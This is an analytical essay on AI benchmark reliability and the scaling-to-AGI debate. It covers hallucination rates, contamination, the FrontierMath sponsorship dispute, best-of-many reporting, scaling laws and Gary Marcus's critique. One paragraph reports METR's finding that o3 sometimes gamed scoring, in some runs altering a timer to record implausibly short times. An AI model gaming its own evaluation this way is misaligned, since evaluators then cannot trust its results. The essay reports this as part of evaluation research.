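OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025, calling them "the smartest models we've released to date" in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025). The system card, the safety report that came with them, shows that both hallucinated more than o1. The first two columns below give the rates OpenAI measured on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The other two are calculated from those rates, assuming that both rates are shares of all the questions.

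| Model | Right (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Neither (%) | Score per 100 questions if each error cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 31 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | −12 |

For every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If only correct answers count, o3 scores 12 points higher, but deducting one point per error puts o1 ahead. (Nobody told the models about a penalty, and they might have been more cautious if someone had.) Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts this pattern. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and that small models such as o4-mini contain less knowledge of the world, but it said more research was needed. On a second test, SimpleQA, the hallucination rates were 44% for o1, 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini. OpenAI designed both evaluations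 to provoke hallucinations, so a user asking ordinary questions would probably have seen fewer.

Four months later, Krietzberg's GPT-5 article reported an improvement in OpenAI's internal tests. There seem to be no published PersonQA rates for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The closest comparison comes from a newer benchmark by Fan and colleagues. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Anthropic's models showed a similar trend, from 79.5% for the small Haiku to 60% for the large Opus. This is a different test, so the figures don't mean that hallucination has become more common since o3. But models of the same general design can differ by 30 points, which is hard to explain if the design alone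 determines the rate. The best GPT model of that generation still hallucinated more than half the time, so the sceptics were right that the problem would not simply go away as models improved.

### Contamination and the FrontierMath dispute

Contamination often happens by accident. Somebody posts a test's questions and answers online, a developer collects that page along with billions of others, and the model is later tested on questions that were in its training data. Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test, but this misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders rarely have the data. Outsiders can instead give a model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or change the names and numbers, as Apple's researchers did with school arithmetic. They can also compare the model's scores on questions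 published before and after its training data ends. A sharp drop on the later questions suggests memorisation, provided they are no harder.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI disclosed in April 2025 that the version of o3 it had announced in December 2024 was trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. That is a lot of training on ARC puzzles, but it is not contamination in the strict sense because the test used separate puzzles. The released o3 was not trained directly on the puzzles, though it may have been exposed to some of them indirectly.

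A dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which o3 set a record, was more serious. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems for the research group Epoch AI, which announced the benchmark in November 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding became public only when the company announced its record the next month. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the questions and the solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would get only the questions. Many of the mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, and conceded that it should have been more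 open with contributors.

Epoch staff said at the time that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke that agreement. But a company can benefit from access to the solutions without training on them, for instance by using them to choose which version of a model to announce. The disclosure also weakens Krietzberg's point that earlier models had probably seen the same tests, since OpenAI's competitors had no comparable access to FrontierMath.

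### Choosing the best result

A company can raise its score without any contamination if it runs many versions of a model and reports the best. If twenty versions are equally good and would each average 50% on tests of this kind, their scores on any one test of 100 questions will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best will typically be about 59%. The extra nine points are luck, and they will disappear on the next test. More attempts at each question or more computing power can also raise a score. Those gains may be real, but customers won't see them unless the model they use gets the same extra attempts or computing power.

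Benchmark gaming is therefore partly a matter of disclosure, and o3 is a mild example. The preview's best score on the ARC puzzles required far more computing power than an ordinary run. The o3 that went on sale in April was a different model, and OpenAI acknowledged to ARC Prize that it used less computing power than the preview. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's chart had a dark bar at about 7% and a lighter one at 25%. *o3*, a forum post about the announcement, took the dark bar to be the score for a single attempt and noted that OpenAI hadn't explained the lighter one, but still considered the 25% genuine. None of these results were faked, but a reader who saw only the highest scores would have expected too much of the product.

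Models can also cheat on a test themselves. The research nonprofit METR found that o3 tried to manipulate the scoring in roughly 1% of its task attempts. In one task, which was to make a computation run faster, it succeeded in cheating in 5 of 24 runs, sometimes by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR gave such runs a score of zero. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented the cheating, and to detect it, METR had to look at what the model did.

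### What fresh problems can rule out

The best protection against memorised answers is a test that developers have never seen, made of newly written problems or of problems whose solutions stay private. An unsolved conjecture, such as those OpenAI's models proved in 2026, is safer still because no answer exists to copy. But a company can train heavily on similar problems, so a high score on a private test may reflect practice at one kind of question rather than a broader ability. A test also becomes less private when a company runs its own model on it for somebody else, because the questions pass through the company's computers and only the answers stay hidden.

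Private tests can also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If every error had affected the expected answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. Many errors were probably less serious, but scores from before the correction are not comparable with later ones. Epoch now reports results on private problems unless it states otherwise, though OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the benchmark.

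The corrected version also keeps the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or no answer earns zero. Under the instructions, the model can submit when it is confident, but it must submit something once it has used 660,000 tokens. A model that is stuck at that point loses nothing by guessing, although a blind guess will rarely be right on problems this hard.

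## Whether scaling leads to general ability

At the GPT-5 briefing, Altman predicted that more computing power and better data would keep making models smarter. The best-known evidence for such forecasts is a set of formulas that researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published in 2020.

### What the scaling laws predict

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. Their measure of error, the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. With plenty of training data, they found that

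L(N) = (N_c ÷ N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so it cuts the error by about 5%. If a model has a loss of 3, it typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. Doubling its size lowers the loss to 2.85 and raises that probability to 5.8%. To halve the loss, a developer would need a model about 9,000 times larger.

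The loss falls in a similar way with more data (the exponent is 0.095) and with more computing power (0.050). Ten times the computing power, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11%. These gains are small, but the trend for computing power held over a hundred-millionfold range, so a company could use cheap training runs to estimate the loss an expensive one would reach.

Despite the name, scaling laws are curves fitted to experiments. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They also advised developers to use additional computing power mainly to train larger models, with model size growing in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent 0.73, and data to computing power raised to 0.27. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to large models such as GPT-3. Two years later, in 2022, researchers at DeepMind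 found instead that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

The formulas also don't predict which abilities a model will have. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens require no hard thinking. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult problem, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to 100%. Its average loss falls by less than 0.0005, about a three-hundredth of the gain from doubling its size in the example above. An ability can also appear suddenly while the underlying improvement is smooth. A model that gets each step of a twenty-step task right 90% of the time will complete the task 12% of the time, but at 99% per step this rises to 82%. It is therefore a mistake to argue from the curve that AGI is coming, or from the 5% that further scaling can't achieve much.

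Kaplan and colleagues tested one kind of generality. They trained their models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then tested them on books, Wikipedia and other text. The models did somewhat worse on the unfamiliar text, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the models grew, so improvements on one kind of text carried over to the others. But all of these texts were ordinary human writing, and the main sceptical argument concerns problems much further from the training data.

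### Marcus's case after GPT-5

Krietzberg interviewed Marcus about GPT-5 for Puck, but the interview is behind the paywall. In his public post announcing it on 12 August 2025, Krietzberg said only that the two talked "to take in the GPT-5 fallout". Marcus had made his case three days earlier in an essay, *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*.

In the essay, Marcus granted that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and had answered several of his first questions correctly. But it still struggled with the rules of chess, confused the parts of objects in pictures and hallucinated, as its predecessors had. He blamed these failures on distribution shift, a difference between the examples a model learned from and the ones it is given later. In a simple example from his early work, a network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones. Every training example ends in 0, so the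 network fails on odd numbers, although people given the same examples see at once that the rule is to copy.

If language models have the same weakness, a bigger model trained on more data will handle more of the familiar problems but still fail on unfamiliar ones. Marcus concluded that "pure scaling simply isn't the path to AGI" and recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He had been making this argument for years. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (February 2025), he wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed.

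The argument is coherent, but the evidence in the essay is weaker than Marcus suggests. He relied on a new Arizona State University study whose abstract calls chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training data. He wrote that the study had found this weakness "even in the latest, greatest models", but its main experiments used small models that the researchers trained from scratch to control exactly what the models had seen. That is a sensible way to study distribution shift, but it can't show how well the largest models generalise, which is what matters for scaling. Most of his other evidence is a collection of mistakes from GPT-5's launch week. They are good evidence against Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a "PhD level expert in anything", but they don't show whether such mistakes were becoming rarer.

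Marcus does not think AGI is impossible. In December 2025 he told an audience that language models were useful, but mainly as a foundation for something else (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

Many researchers shared his doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, and 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

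The survey had 475 participants. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research; 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Not all of them answered every question. Slightly over 55%, or roughly 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning. The 76% is therefore a share of those who answered the AGI question, not necessarily of all 475 participants.

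The Decoder reported the survey result as scepticism about language models. That inference is fair even though the question covered every current approach, because anyone who doubts that scaling all of them would be enough must also doubt that scaling language models would. But the question was only about scaling, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a language model with some new kind of training to become an AGI.

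The survey measures opinion, and it dates from before GPT-5 and the proofs of 2026. Academic researchers know the field well, but some have a stake in the answer, as do employees of AI companies. 61.8% of respondents estimated that symbolic techniques, the older approach based on explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. Krietzberg did not cite the survey in "Slaughterhouse GPT-5", although it would have supported him better than two professors' first impressions.

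### What companies scale now

GPT-5's launch was a poor test of scaling, partly because of the trouble with its router. Epoch AI also estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out that February. If so, GPT-5's modest gains are weak evidence about the effects of scaling. GPT-4.5 was closer to a pure test, because OpenAI had made it much larger without training it to reason step by step. OpenAI later scrapped it, as Krietzberg mentioned in passing. Marcus's case would have been stronger if he had focused on GPT-4.5.

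The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) thought GPT-5 continued the steady improvement of the previous two or three years. He attributed the backlash to the number in its name and the way Altman had talked about it. On this view, users were disappointed because they expected a jump, so their disappointment was not evidence that progress had stopped.

By then companies were also scaling more than pretraining, the only stage Kaplan and colleagues had studied. Reasoning models also use a great deal of computing power for reinforcement learning and for writing long chains of thought. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport compared pretraining to building a car and everything afterwards to souping it up. Marcus, in *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, approvingly quoted Newport's conclusion about a souped-up Camry, that "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari".

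Newport's comparison assumes that later training adds little, which was already doubtful when he wrote it. By then, DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning alone to make a pretrained model far better at competition mathematics. A better objection is that the gains were concentrated in subjects where a program can check the answer. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies describing the 2025 models as much more useful than the 2024 ones, despite their better benchmark scores. This was only his impression, but he was right to ask about usefulness.

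Pure scaling, which means making pretraining bigger without changing the method, could stop well short of AGI even if reinforcement learning, test-time compute and tool use kept improving the same models. Krietzberg's statement of the sceptical view allows for this. In Puck's *Amazon's A.G.I. Prime* (2025), published twelve days after GPT-5's release, he described a "growing acknowledgement" that large language models "alone" were probably not up to the task.

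However, this also lets each side count every success as support for its view. If a model proves a theorem after heavy reinforcement learning, an enthusiast can credit the extra computing power, while Marcus can reply that pretraining wasn't enough. According to its description, his conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, explains why the field is quietly abandoning the "just scale it" hypothesis. Even if the field is abandoning it, we still don't know what the replacement can do. The disagreement can't be tested until someone names a kind of task at which these systems should keep failing.

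### Other routes in Krietzberg's reporting

Danielle Perszyk, a cognitive scientist at Amazon's AGI lab, told Krietzberg that the ingredients of a good agent are "categorically different" from those behind language models. An agent is a system that takes actions rather than just writing text. Her lab wants to train agents on a much more diverse range of skills and human interactions, which she described as the only path to generalisation. She defines AGI as a system that can do everything a person can do on a computer, which is an easier standard to meet than IBM's.

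Krietzberg was interested in Nova Act, Amazon's model for operating a web browser, but cautious about it. Amazon had reported that it was 90% reliable on certain business tasks, and he pointed out that mistakes can do much more harm when a system acts than when it only writes. Even an agent that is 90% reliable on each task is likely to fail at least once if it has to complete many in a row.

In July 2025 Krietzberg spoke to Anastasis Germanidis, a co-founder of the video company Runway, about world models, which predict how a scene or environment will change, such as what happens when a glass is knocked off a table. Marcus also thinks AGI will need explicit world models, though he doesn't necessarily mean networks that learn to predict video. Aloe, a start-up Krietzberg covered that September, took a different approach and made a system that builds its own tools. If a model writes a program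 to add up a column of figures, the program follows explicit rules, so this is arguably a modest form of the neurosymbolic AI that Marcus recommends. The Runway and Aloe articles are paywalled, and their public summaries don't show whether Krietzberg thought either approach would lead to AGI.

### What the 2026 proofs add

The strong form of Marcus's argument is that bigger models will keep failing at unfamiliar problems. That is hard to reconcile with the proofs OpenAI's models found in October 2026. Marcus could reply that the theorems were new but the techniques were in the training data. We can't tell from the proofs alone how much a problem can differ from the training data before a model fails at it.

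The proofs are also weak evidence of general ability. Mathematics is only one subject, and it is unusually convenient for training because a program can check a formal proof. A system could be better than any mathematician at proving theorems and still be poor at running a business or judging whether an experiment was worth doing, and IBM's definition of AGI requires all three abilities. The proofs also don't show that scaling alone is enough, because OpenAI has disclosed too little about its methods for outsiders to tell how much bigger pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute each contributed.
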